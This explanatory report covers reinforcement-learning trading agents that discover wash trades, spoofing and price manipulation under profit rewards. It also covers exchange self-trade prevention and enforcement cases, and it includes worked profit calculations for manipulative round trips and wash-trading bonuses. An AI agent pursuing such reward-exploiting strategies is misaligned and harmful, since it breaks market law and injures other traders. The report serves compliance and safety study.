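# How AI trading agents can be kept from wash trades and other forbidden trading

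## Order books, forbidden trades and agents that learn from reward

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide on orders and send them to a financial market. Many of these programs follow rules that a person wrote, such as selling an equal slice of a holding every minute. Others learn their own rules by trial and error, usually in a simulated market, and keep whatever made money. Market law forbids some ways of making money, and a program trained only on profit is not told which ones. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) found that a program told only to maximise profit in a simulated stock market discovered an illegal strategy without prompting. Whether a developer can prevent this depends a good deal on the rule, since a computer can check some market rules instantly and others hardly at all.

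### The limit order book

Most exchanges process orders through a limit order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders ranked by price and then by time of arrival. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) includes a small example, with quantities in lots, the unit of trade.

| Price | Lots buyers want | Lots sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
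| 103 | | 6 |
| 102 | | 5 |
| 101 | | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | |
| 99 | 4 | |
| 98 | 6 | |

The best bid is the highest price a buyer offers, here 100. The best ask is the lowest price a seller will take, here 101. The gap between them is the spread, and traders commonly use the midpoint, 100.5, as the current price. Every order in the table is a limit order, which specifies a price and rests in the book until someone trades against it. A market order specifies no price and trades at once with the best resting orders on the other side.

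In the example, an algorithm has five lots to sell, with one resting in the book at 101, two at 102 and two at 103. It cancels one lot at 102 and one at 103, which removes them without a trade, and sends a market order to sell two lots. That order fills at 100, against the two lots that have waited longest there. The algorithm has now received 200 and has three lots left to sell. Only one lot remains on the bid at 100. A market order for four lots would have used up all three at 100 and taken one at 99, leaving 99 as the new best bid. A price change caused by an agent's own trading is called its market impact.

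A limit order can also trade immediately if its price reaches that of a resting order on the other side. It fills at the resting order's price, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) points out, so a buyer who enters this book with a limit of 103 pays only 101 for the first two lots.

The book may change between an agent's decision and the arrival of its order. CME Group, a large US operator of futures exchanges, describes a customer who wants 500 contracts when exactly 500 are on sale at the best ask. A single order buys them all. If the customer sends two orders of 250 instead, another participant's cancellation of 150 can arrive between them. The second order then buys only 100 contracts, and the other 150 rest in the book as a new best bid. Cancelling is ordinary and nobody here has done anything wrong, but any compliance check that uses a snapshot of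 the book may be relying on outdated information.

### Self-trades, wash trades and spoofing

A self-trade is a fill in which one account or firm is on both sides, whether or not anyone intended it. In the book above, the algorithm's lot at 101 is second in the queue. If another program at the same firm sends a market order to buy two lots, it buys the first from another firm and the second from the algorithm, which is a self-trade. The exchange reports two lots of volume, although only one has changed owner.

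In a wash trade, the same owner is in effect both buyer and seller, so the market records volume but no ownership or risk changes hands. Legal definitions usually also require a purpose. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, describes transactions meant to give the appearance of purchases and sales "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". An accidental self-trade lacks that purpose but can still mislead. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2014), unintentional self-trades have sometimes made up more than 5% of a security's volume in a day.

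Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they execute. It works because other traders read the order book. Cheridito and Weiss note that more volume on the bid side than on the ask side makes a price rise more likely. A spoofer who owns stock might add 20 lots to the bids at 99, wait for other buyers to raise their prices, sell to them, and then cancel the 20 lots.

The term "wash sale" has two meanings in US law. The SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that in tax law it means a sale at a loss by an investor who also buys substantially identical securities within 30 days before or after. The investor cannot deduct the loss, but the trade itself is lawful. In commodities law, the term refers to a forbidden trade. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* bans any transaction that is "commonly known to the trade" as a wash sale. From here on, this report uses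 "wash trade" for the forbidden trade and "wash sale" for the tax event.

### How a trading agent learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to choose actions that maximise accumulated reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the situation changes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

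The state of Byrd's simple stock-trading agent is a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it holds stock, whether it has unfilled orders and whether selling now would reach its profit target. It can take six actions: buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell the holding, cancel all open orders, refresh the earlier offer, or do nothing. Its reward is the gain or loss in dollars when it closes a position, minus a small charge for every message it sends to the exchange.

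Immediate reward is a poor guide to good trading, because buying a stock earns nothing until the agent sells it. Q-learning, the method Byrd uses, deals with this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This Q-value is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After every step the program corrects the estimate:

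Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose the estimate for placing a buy order just under the market is $10. The agent places the order, pays a $1 message charge, and reaches a state whose best action has an estimate of $30. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bracket comes to −1 + 27 − 10 = 16, so the estimate rises from $10 to $11.60. It rises even though the action has only cost money so far, because the update includes the value of the next state. Over many repetitions, a profit at the end of a long sequence raises the value of every action that led to it. An agent can therefore learn to place orders that never fill if something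 profitable tends to follow.

During training, the agent must also try actions that look worse, or it would never discover better ones. These experiments are harmless in a simulator, but on a real exchange each one would be a real order.

Larger agents have the same structure. The state that Cheridito and Weiss use includes prices, volumes, recent order flow and the queue position of each of the agent's own orders. This is far too much for a table of Q-values, so they train a neural network that turns the state directly into probabilities for actions. They calculate the reward by taking the cash the agent receives, subtracting what the same lots would have sold for at the opening bid, and then dividing by the number of lots the agent started with. An agent that starts with five lots and an opening bid of 100 gets a reward of 0.2 for a lot sold at 101 and zero for a lot sold at 100.

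### What a profit reward leaves out

In one training run, an agent might buy a share at $100 and sell it at $110 after good news comes out. In another, it might buy at $100, post a stack of sham bids, sell at $110 after other traders raise their own bids in response, and then cancel the stack. Leaving aside message charges, both runs earn $10. The reward formula has no term for why the price rose, so both runs raise the Q-values by similar amounts. If sham bids reliably bring $111, learning will favour them. The law does not appear anywhere in the calculation, so the agent never weighs it against the extra dollar.

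Machine-learning researchers use the term reward misspecification for an objective that does not fully capture the behaviour its designers want. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) connect the idea to trading, where an agent trained to maximise profit may learn to exploit its own market impact because doing so is profitable. The problem was already visible in an earlier model. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave a simulated trader honest and manipulative versions of each purchase and sale, and asked when the manipulative ones would be optimal. The answer depended on trading costs and on how easily the trader could find a counterparty, not on the label "manipulative" itself.

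A trading agent can learn to manipulate a market even when its reward includes no bonus for doing so. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes an agent trained by evolutionary search in a simulated market. With a bonus for completed cycles of manipulation, the agent went through 8 to 10 cycles and made an average profit of 43%. When only the final return was rewarded, it still went through 6 to 11 cycles and made 51%. This comparison shows that the bonus did not cause the manipulation, but it cannot establish the paper's further conclusion that the strategy is optimal for that market.

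Adding the legal penalty to the reward may not deter an agent because, as Byrd points out, penalties for breaking financial regulations may arrive years after the conduct. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a $1 million fine that arrives 1,000 steps later has a present value of about $43. In a simulator with no regulator, the fine never arrives. Even if the fine is prompt, the agent still has an incentive to break the rule whenever the extra profit exceeds the expected fine. For example, a forbidden trade that brings an extra $100 and carries a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine has an expected gain of $50.

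Plain wash trades are a partial exception, because a profit reward mildly discourages them. An agent that sells one lot to itself at 101 pays 101, receives 101 and loses the fees. It has an incentive to do this only if the trade increases its profit elsewhere, for instance if the reported volume draws in other buyers. Otherwise, wash trades are more likely to happen by accident, when orders from two programs at one firm match in the order book.

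### Three kinds of rule

Market rules differ in how much a program must see before it can tell whether an order breaks them.

Some rules apply to a single order. CME Group's systems enforce credit limits and maximum order sizes before an order enters the book, and futures with a daily price limit cannot trade beyond it. A system can also check a single order for self-trades if it has an up-to-date list of the firm's own resting orders. Single-order rules suit automatic enforcement best because a program can evaluate them before the order reaches the market. A shield, a component that blocks or replaces an agent's proposed action, needs this kind of test.

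Other rules concern a sequence of orders, each of which may be acceptable on its own. In an example from Byrd, a trader buys at the market, places three buy orders below the best bid, sells at the market and then cancels the three orders. This looks like spoofing, though the same eight messages in a different sequence do not. A few sequence rules are exact, such as the tax rule with its 30-day windows. CME Group also counts how many messages a firm sends for each fill, with a benchmark of 50 to 1 for corn and 20 to 1 for live cattle, and charges $1,000 per product group for each day on which a firm exceeds it. Many other rules are vaguer. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for US brokers, requires firms to have procedures to prevent "a pattern or practice" of self-trades by related algorithms, but FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) does not specify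 how many self-trades make a pattern.

The hardest rules to automate depend on a trader's purpose or on how the market reacts. Spoofing is the standard example of a violation that depends on purpose, since US law defines it by "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, also post orders at many prices and cancel most of them as the market moves. Their messages can look much like a spoofer's, and the log does not record why anyone cancelled. Rules that depend on the market's reaction are hard to check because, when the price rises after a large purchase, the purchase may have pushed it up or news may have arrived in the same minute. To tell which, a checker needs an estimate of what the price would have done without the trade.

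The same event can fall under all three kinds of rule. A system can detect a self-trade just before it happens, and a firm can count self-trades over a month. Under the definition in CME Group's *Wash Trades*, whether they amount to wash trading depends on whether the parties intended to take a genuine market position. A safeguard that stops every oversized order may still be unable to tell a spoofer from a market maker, so this section compares the following cases by the kind of rule involved.

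## Wash trades: what the law forbids and how exchanges stop self-trades

An exchange can detect that a firm is about to trade with itself if it knows which orders belong to the firm. Whether the trade would also be an illegal wash trade depends on the market, because the rules for US futures, US securities and European markets forbid much the same conduct but differ in what a person must have intended or known to break them.

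### What each rule requires about intent

Section 4c(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act prohibits wash sales in US futures. It applies to anyone who offers, enters into or confirms a forbidden transaction. It also forbids fictitious sales, accommodation trades (in which one trader takes the other side as a favour and not in open competition), and any transaction used to report a price that is "not a true and bona fide price". None of this wording mentions intent, although the ban on spoofing in the same section does. Even so, not every self-trade is illegal, because "wash sale" is a technical term, and the CFTC's glossary includes a purpose in its definition.

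Section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act explicitly requires that a person be trying to create "a false or misleading appearance of active trading" or a false impression of the market for the security. A person with that purpose may not make a trade that leaves beneficial ownership unchanged, meaning that the same person still stands to gain or lose from the security. Nor may they enter a buy order knowing that someone has entered, or will enter, a sell order of about the same size at about the same time and price. Two traders who pass shares back and forth can break this second ban even though the shares change hands. How a court would find the necessary purpose when a learned policy chose the trade is part of a wider problem with intent in manipulation law.

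CME Group's Rule 534 is easier to break. It covers anyone who places or accepts opposing orders and "knows or reasonably should know" that they are meant to escape real market risk. CME Group's *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2020) divides the offence into a result and an intent. The result is a purchase and a sale of the same instrument, at the same or a similar price, for accounts with the same or overlapping owners. The exchange can infer the intent if the parties arranged their orders in a way they should have known would produce this result. An operator who never wanted a self-trade, but ignored repeated self-trades in the logs, may therefore break the rule.

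Under Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation includes any transaction or order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The text does not require intent. A trader has a defence if the reasons were legitimate and the conduct followed a market practice that the authorities accept. An annex lists indicators for the authorities to consider, including whether the transactions left beneficial ownership unchanged and how much of the day's volume the trader accounted for, but no indicator proves manipulation by itself. An agent that produces a lot of volume through accidental self-trades is at greater legal risk under this text than under section 9(a)(1).

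### Two algorithms at one firm

A large firm may run dozens of trading programs, and their orders will sometimes match by coincidence. CME Group does not count such a match as a wash trade if independent traders in different groups run the programs, act in good faith and do not know of each other's orders. The firm must be able to show this independence.

CME Group is stricter when the same person or team controls the programs. If the programs trade with each other on "more than an incidental basis", the exchange may treat the trades as wash trades. The same standard applies to a single algorithm that trades against its own orders. The exchange judges self-matches against the algorithm's other activity and the volume in that market rather than by a fixed number, so ten self-matches might be trivial in a busy contract but serious in an option that rarely trades.

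For US stocks, FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* bars a brokerage firm from reporting a trade unless it believes the trade is genuine. Under the rule's Supplementary Material .02, unintentional self-trades generally are genuine, but a firm must have procedures against a pattern of them from one algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones. This duty does not cover self-trades between unrelated algorithms, which generally count as genuine.

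FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they are within the smallest unit of the firm that has its own effective internal controls. It reasons that programs in such a unit could communicate or would have the same supervisors. A firm can rebut the presumption by showing that information barriers separate the algorithms, that different people supervise them, or that they operate independently in some other way. A deliberate wash trade is illegal whether or not the algorithms are related.

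Suppose one desk trains an agent and runs three copies of it in the same stock. FINRA would presume that the copies are related, and the firm would need procedures to stop them from repeatedly trading with each other. Now suppose another desk, which has its own supervisors and cannot see the first desk's orders, runs a fourth copy. Trades between that copy and the other three would generally count as genuine. All four copies have the same policy, so a developer cannot tell from the software alone which of them FINRA would presume to be related.

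### When a reward favours wash trading

Many exchanges charge a fee to the taker, the trader whose order executes immediately, and pay a smaller rebate to the maker, the trader whose resting order it meets. In a self-trade, the firm is both. If the taker fee is $0.30 per lot and the maker rebate is $0.20 (both figures are invented), each self-traded lot costs the firm $0.10.

If f is the fee per lot, r the rebate per lot and n the number of self-traded lots, wash trading is profitable when it brings in more than n(f − r) from some other source. A reward that counts only trading profit usually contains no such source, but a designer can easily add one by accident.

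A developer who wants an active agent might add a bonus of $0.06 for every lot it trades. A self-traded lot counts twice, once as a purchase and once as a sale, so it earns $0.12 and costs $0.10 in net fees. The agent gains $0.02 on each one and has no reason to stop. Self-trading loses money only if the bonus is below $0.05, half the net fee. A developer who forgot the double counting would put that threshold at $0.10.

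A volume target works differently because the firm earns nothing until it reaches the target. Suppose an exchange pays $10,000 to any firm that trades a million lots in a month, and a firm is 60,000 lots short on the last day. It can make up the difference with 30,000 self-traded lots, which cost $3,000 and leave a gain of $7,000. Wash trading would be profitable for any shortfall under 200,000 lots. A learning agent would have some trouble finding this strategy, since every self-trade before the last one loses money. It could find it if its training covered many month-ends and it could observe how much volume was still missing.

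Exchanges know about this incentive. CME Group recommends that firms in its volume programs use software to prevent self-trades, and it gives extra scrutiny to any that occur. Its examples of forbidden conduct include participants in a rebate program who trade similar quantities with each other and end up with their original positions. *U.S. Futures Exchanges Disciplinary Actions Alert* (Perlman, Brooks and colleagues) describes a settled case from 2014 and 2015 in which a trader entered many opposing orders in interest-rate futures, knowing that they would match. The trader's employer took part in CME's market-maker program for those futures.

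Wash trading can also make money by moving the price. An agent that already holds 5,000 lots might spend $200 trading 2,000 lots with itself. If the extra volume attracts buyers and the agent sells its holding for five cents more per lot, it gains $250, for a net profit of $50. This is riskier than collecting a bonus because it depends on how other traders respond.

Traders can also have motives for wash trading that are unrelated to volume or price, such as avoiding delivery. In certain futures, the exchange assigns physical delivery of the commodity to whoever has held a long position (a purchase not yet sold) the longest. A trader can sell and immediately buy back to get a newer date. CME Group allows this only if the two trades are independent, competitive and exposed to market risk. It is sensible for a developer to charge an agent for taking delivery, but doing so may give the agent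 a reason to arrange a wash trade.

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of agent in a simulation using hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Each agent could be out of the market, half invested or fully invested. The "manipulator" received a bonus proportional to the change in its position, which the researchers describe as a stylised proxy for front-running and wash trading. They deliberately built this behaviour into the reward, so the agent did not discover it. The agent could not have made a wash trade, because the simulation had no order book and no agent's trades affected the price.

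The formula does show when such a bonus outweighs trading costs. The basic reward subtracts c|Δe| / (σ + ε) when the agent changes its position by Δe, where c is the transaction cost, σ is recent volatility and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. The manipulator's bonus is κ|Δe|. If the bonus is simply added to the basic reward, trading in itself increases the reward whenever κ is greater than c / (σ + ε). With a cost of 0.1% and hourly volatility of 1%, the threshold is about 0.1, and it falls to about 0.05 if volatility doubles. This link to volatility may partly explain why short-term volatility was among the three inputs that most influenced the manipulator's choices.

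Aldridge and colleagues also report that the manipulator had the fewest hours with losses above 2%, but that its bad periods lasted longest. They base this on one training run per configuration and on reading the charts by eye, so the result is weak evidence about how real manipulators affect markets.

### How an exchange prevents a self-trade

Exchanges run self-trade prevention themselves. CME Group's *CME Globex Self-Match Prevention* describes the version on Globex, the company's electronic trading platform. The customer first registers a seven-digit identifier, which can cover several accounts under common ownership. The customer's software then puts the identifier on every order. It can also specify which order Globex should cancel if two of the customer's orders would trade with each other.

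Globex checks the identifiers only when a buy order and a sell order are about to trade. If both orders have the same identifier, it cancels one of them instead of matching them. An instruction on the incoming order specifies which one to cancel. If there is no instruction, Globex cancels the resting order and continues to process the incoming one. Because the check happens inside the matching system, it avoids the outdated snapshots that can mislead a check at the firm. The service is free, and CME Group says it does not slow orders down, since every order goes through the same check with or without an identifier.

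Which order gets cancelled greatly affects the outcome. Suppose a firm's selling program has five lots on offer at 101, at the front of the queue, and another firm has four lots behind them. The first firm's buying program then sends an order for eight lots at 101. The table shows the result under four common modes.

| Mode | The firm's own orders | Lots bought from the other firm | Left in the book at 101 |
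|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel newest | Buy order disappears, sell order stays | 0 | 9 lots on offer |
| Cancel oldest | Sell order disappears, buy order continues | 4 | A bid for 4 lots |
| Cancel both | Both disappear | 0 | 4 lots on offer |
| Decrement | Both shrink by 5, leaving a buy order for 3 | 3 | 1 lot on offer |

Without self-trade prevention, the firm would buy five lots from itself and three from the other firm, and one lot would remain on offer. Decrement mode therefore leaves the firm's holdings and the order book as the self-trade would have, but without the five lots of false volume. The other modes change the outcome. Under "cancel oldest", for example, the selling program loses its place at the front of the queue because of an order from another program, about which it may have no information. A learning agent whose training included no such cancellations would then be in an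 unfamiliar state.

When a customer's own orders would trade with each other, Globex lets the customer choose whether to cancel the newest or the oldest order. The crypto exchange Bybit also lets customers cancel both, according to its *Self Match Prevention*. Some other exchanges offer decrement, which cancels the smaller order and reduces the larger one by the same amount.

In a worked example from CME Group, two orders from the same owner carry conflicting instructions. An incoming order to buy 1,000 lots at up to 1302 first buys 560 lots at 1301 and 10 at 1302, then reaches 20 lots offered by the same owner. The resting order's instruction is to cancel the incoming order, and the incoming order's is to cancel the resting one. Globex follows the incoming order's instruction and removes the 20 lots. The incoming order then buys 30 lots from the next seller, and its remaining 400 lots rest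 in the book as a bid.

The check sometimes cancels more orders than necessary. In markets that fill orders strictly by time, Globex cancels only orders that would have traded with each other. In markets with other matching methods, such as sharing each trade among the resting orders, it cancels any of the owner's orders that could have traded at that price. Market makers often send many quotes in one message, and if one of those quotes would trade with an order from the same owner, Globex can cancel all the resting quotes in that product group. Each cancellation also counts towards CME Group's measure of how many messages a firm sends, with a weight of three.

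An agent could also learn to misuse the self-trade check. Under the default mode, a small incoming order can remove a much larger resting order from the same owner, and the exchange records the cancellation as its own. A spoofer might use this to withdraw a large order without sending a cancellation. CME Group monitors how customers use the function and warns that using it for anything but a genuine purpose may break its rules.

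### What the check misses

The check compares only identifiers, so if an order arrives on Globex without one, the self-trade goes ahead. Bybit's version has a similar weakness. According to Bybit, an order's prevention setting stops applying once the order is in the book, so a new order without a setting will trade with the same customer's resting order even if the resting order had prevention switched on. A firm with ten trading programs therefore needs all ten to fill in the field correctly.

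Two accounts with different identifiers can trade with each other, and the exchange may not know that they have the same owner. In a case from 2021 and 2022, CME Group alleged that a trader had entered currency futures orders that matched orders entered by the trader and the trader's wife for accounts with common ownership. According to FX News Group's *CME Group suspends trader from access to trading floor*, the aim was to move positions between the accounts and avoid margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. An identifier check would have helped only if the couple had registered the accounts under the same identifier.

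Globex's check misses some self-trades even when the identifiers are correct. It does not cover orders that customers enter before the market opens and that match at the opening, or implied orders, which the exchange creates by combining other orders. Suppose a firm places an order to buy March futures and sell June futures as a package, paying up to 10 more for March than it receives for June. If someone else is bidding 200 for June, Globex can combine the two orders into an implied bid of 210 for March. If the firm has separately offered March futures at 210, it can end up selling to itself. CME Group treats self-trades of this kind as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

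The check cannot catch prearranged trades between two different owners. CME Group (2026) describes charges against Sea Lee, a retail trader in South Korea, over trades in gold options in August and September 2024. According to the charges, one trader would enter an order at a better price than anyone else was offering, and another would trade against it seconds later. The better price put the order at the front of the queue, so no other order could be filled ahead of it. CME Group brought the case under its rule against prearranged trades, not Rule 534, but two traders could use the same technique for a wash trade by doing it twice, with the second trade reversing the first.

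CME Group calls this an indirect wash trade. It can also involve a third party, as when a firm sells to a dealer and then buys back at nearly the same price. If the two trades take place on separate exchanges, no single matching system holds both orders. In November 2025 DMIST, which sets standards for the derivatives industry, published a standard for self-trade prevention. Mondo Visione reported that it is for exchanges worldwide and includes a registry of unique identifiers and clear documentation of which products and order types each exchange covers. The standard should make self-trade prevention more consistent, but a matching system can still cancel only the orders it holds.

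A detector that examines trades afterwards should look for indirect wash trades. One sign is a group of accounts that trade heavily with each other in short bursts and finish with unchanged positions. Honest market makers also trade heavily and often finish the day with almost no position, so the detector would need to check who traded with whom as well as the totals.

A firm can prevent the simplest cases with its own pre-trade check. When one owner has legitimate reasons both to buy and to sell, CME Group advises completing the first order before entering the second. Waiting a few seconds is not enough, since the first order may still be in the book. A program can enforce this advice by holding back any order while an opposing order from the same owner is open. This rule delays some orders, and a market-making agent could not work under it because it needs to have bids and offers in the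 book at the same time.

### Enforcement against automated wash trading

According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2024), the trading firm Budo entered numerous opposing orders for the same account in small Bitcoin and Ether futures between November 2022 and February 2023, some by hand and some through an automated system. The exchange's staff or others notified the firm several times that its orders were matching each other. Budo relied on incorrect information that its clearing firm, the company that settles its trades, had enabled self-match prevention. A disciplinary panel found that Budo should have known its orders would match each other and that it had failed to supervise its trading. Budo paid $50,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

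FX News Group's *CME Group fines Tanius Technology for alleged violations of CBOT rules* covers a May 2025 case in which the firm's automated system traded with itself in Treasury futures between March and October 2023. Tanius had built its own wash-trade controls but had not applied them across all its strategies or explained them properly to its traders. It paid $95,000, also without admitting or denying the findings. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2020) describes an earlier case, in which an algorithm that a trader named AuBuchon had designed and deployed in a hurry in December 2018 malfunctioned and made numerous self-trades in options on Treasury notes. The panel blamed poor design and testing, and the lack of effective self-trade prevention.

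CME Group did not describe any of these systems as learning from reward, and it did not find in any of the three cases that anyone had set out to create false volume. For Budo and Tanius, it was enough that the firm knew about the self-trades and failed to stop them. The same reasoning would apply to a firm whose learning agent kept trading with itself, whatever the agent's reward was.

Deliberate wash trading by algorithm has been easier to find in crypto markets. CLS Global, a company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to generate volume for a token called NexFundAI, which turned out to be part of a US criminal investigation. According to the Justice Department, an employee said on a video call that the company's algorithm "basically does self-trades" from multiple wallets "so it's not visible". The stated aim was to help the token meet exchanges' listing requirements and attract buyers,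 so prosecutors did not need to infer the purpose from trading data. This was a volume target of the kind described above, and the use of separate wallets would defeat any check based on a shared identifier.

CLS Global consented to a judgment in April 2025 that included a $425,000 civil penalty and the return of $3,000 in gains, according to the SEC's *CLS Global FZC LLC* (2025). The company could offset these sums against payments in the criminal case. The penalty was about 140 times the gain, so the scheme would make money on average only if the chance of being caught was below roughly 0.7%.

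Other crypto cases have ended more leniently. *SEC Walks Away From Five Crypto Wash Trading Cases* (Corso, 2026) reported in April that the SEC had dropped its cases against five people and companies accused of wash trading. In July 2026 the SEC proposed a settlement with Gotbit, another company accused of generating artificial volume. *Gotbit Consulting LLC a/k/a Gotbit Hedge Fund and Fedor Kedrov* (SEC, 2026) sets out a permanent ban on taking part in securities offerings or trades, but no civil penalty. Gotbit had already pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received five years' probation. Because outcomes vary this much, a developer who tried to deter an agent by subtracting the expected fine from its reward would have little basis for estimating that fine.

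## A learning agent that finds profitable price manipulation

An exchange can cancel a firm's trades with itself, but an agent can also profit by moving the price through real trades with others. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a learning agent would find such a strategy in a simulated market. Their agent starts with no shares, can buy or sell at each of 21 steps, and must end with no shares. The price has no trend of its own, so apart from luck, the agent can profit only from its trades' effect on the price.

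### Round trips that pay on average

A round trip is a sequence of trades that leaves the trader with the same holding as at the start. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) worked out which kinds of market impact let a trader profit from round trips without knowing anything about the asset. They define a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit, though any single attempt can lose money. Later work also calls this dynamic arbitrage. The definition does not require deception or intent, so it is much broader than manipulation in law.

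The result depends on how long a trade's effect on the price lasts. Temporary impact changes only the price the trader gets for that order, while permanent impact also changes all later prices. If permanent impact depends only on the size of the trade and stays the same over time, it must be linear to rule out manipulation, so a trade of six shares must move the price six times as far as a trade of one. Temporary impact does not have to be linear.

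To see why, suppose a trade of six shares moves the price less than six times as far as a trade of one share does. A trader can then buy one share at a time and sell six at a time. The purchases push the price up further than the sales push it down, so the average selling price can exceed the average purchase price. In the proof by Huberman and Stanzl, the gain from repeating such trades grows with the square of the number of trades. The costs of temporary impact grow only in proportion to that number, so with enough trades the gain exceeds the costs.

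### Slow buying and fast selling

In the model that Tsaknaki and colleagues use, the agent trades v shares at each step, with a positive v for a purchase and a negative v for a sale. The price then changes as follows:

S_t = S_{t−1} + θ · sign(v_t) · |v_t|^δ + σξ_t

The middle term is the permanent impact. It is positive for purchases and negative for sales, θ sets its strength, and δ sets how quickly it grows with the size of the trade. The last term is random noise, where ξ is a draw from a standard normal distribution and σ is the volatility. The agent trades at a price of S_{t−1} + κv_t, where κv_t is the temporary impact. It makes large purchases more expensive and large sales less rewarding.

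Impact is linear when δ is 1. The experiment sets δ to 0.1, so trading six times as fast moves the price only about 1.2 times as far per step. How far the price moves therefore depends mostly on how many steps the agent spends buying or selling. The agent can push the price up by buying a little at each of many steps, then sell everything in a few steps before the price has fallen far.

The simplest version uses one speed for buying and another for selling. If the agent buys α shares at each of n steps and sells them evenly over the remaining T − n, its expected gain is α^(1+δ)·A − α²·B, where:

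A = (nθ/2) · [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) · (n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κ · [n + n²/(T − n)]

The first term in the gain comes from moving the price, and the second subtracts the temporary cost. The best buying speed for a given n is [(1 + δ)A / 2B]^(1/(1−δ)). With T = 21, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, the best plan is to buy for 18 steps and sell for three. A is then about 0.01495 and B is 0.0378, which gives a buying speed of about 0.184 shares per step.

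| | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 18 | 3 |
| Shares per step | 0.184 | 1.101 |
| Total change in price | +0.00152 | −0.00030 |
| Average price before temporary cost, relative to the start | +0.00072 | +0.00142 |
| Temporary cost | 0.000182 | 0.001092 |

The agent buys and sells about 3.3 shares. The difference between its average buying and selling prices earns it 0.002316, and temporary costs take 0.001274, leaving an expected gain of about 0.00104 in the model's price units. The price ends about 0.0012 above where it started.

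With linear impact and the same θ and κ, these trades would lose about 0.00106. The gain also depends on trading in small amounts. Temporary costs grow with the square of the trading speed, so doubling every trade would turn the gain into a small loss.

### What the agent was given, and how it performed

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for actions that can take any value in a range. Ordinary Q-learning compares the Q-values of all the available actions, which is impractical when an agent can trade any amount between −15 and 15 shares. DDPG instead uses one neural network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to choose a trade. Training adjusts the actor towards trades with higher estimated Q-values, and random noise is added to the trades so that the agent tries different amounts.

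The agent observed only its holding, the time step and the current price, and was not told the impact formula. The researchers trained it for 500 episodes, each a complete round trip, and then tested the learned policy on 1,000 new simulated round trips. They did this at three levels of volatility.

They compared DDPG with two strategies calculated from the true parameters: the two-speed plan and a plan from SLSQP, a numerical optimiser that could choose a different trade at every step. They also ran SLSQP with parameters estimated by fitting the correct formula to either 500 or 5,000 simulated purchases at steady speeds. Because these estimates varied a lot, they repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

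The table shows the average gain per round trip in units of 0.0001. For the first three methods, the brackets contain the p-value, which is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. For the last two, they contain the share of the 100 repetitions in which the average differed significantly from zero.

| Method | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
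| DDPG | 5 (p = 0.001) | 5 (p = 0.01) | 11 (p = 0.40) |
| Two-speed plan, true parameters | 13 (p = 0.01) | 14 (p = 0.07) | 32 (p = 0.48) |
| SLSQP, true parameters | 23 (p = 0.02) | 25 (p = 0.11) | 48 (p = 0.58) |
| SLSQP, estimates from 5,000 purchases | 13 (36%) | 1 (5%) | −4,082 (33%) |
| SLSQP, estimates from 500 purchases | −1,071 (54%) | −2,562 (34%) | −5,942 (46%) |

DDPG made a significant profit at the two lower volatilities but not at the highest. At σ = 0.003, it was the only method with a significant profit, although the paper's text also describes the gains of the two-speed plan and of SLSQP with 5,000 purchases as significant. The two-speed plan had a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. SLSQP with 5,000 purchases was significant in 5% of repetitions, about as often as a strategy with no true gain would be.

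DDPG still gained much less on average than either strategy with the true parameters. It passed the test because its results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.0077 at σ = 0.003, compared with 0.0257 for the two-speed plan. This suggests that DDPG held fewer shares. If it built up its holding at a steady pace, the spread of its results implies a peak holding of about one share, compared with 3.3 for the two-speed plan.

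The paper concludes more broadly that DDPG can beat a method that knows the correct formula but has to estimate the parameters. DDPG did earn more at every volatility when the estimates came from 500 purchases, but with 5,000 purchases SLSQP earned more at σ = 0.002. The comparison is also uneven, because DDPG could try purchases and sales of any permitted size and see the results. The estimates came only from steady purchases of less than one share per step, so SLSQP had to extrapolate to sales and to much larger trades. At σ = 0.003, the estimate of δ from 500 purchases was 0.79, with a standard error of 0.94, when the true value was 0.1.

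### Telling the gain from noise

The formula for the two-speed plan's expected gain does not include volatility, so the true gain is about 0.00104 in all three columns of the table. The p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.48 because higher volatility makes the gain harder to detect.

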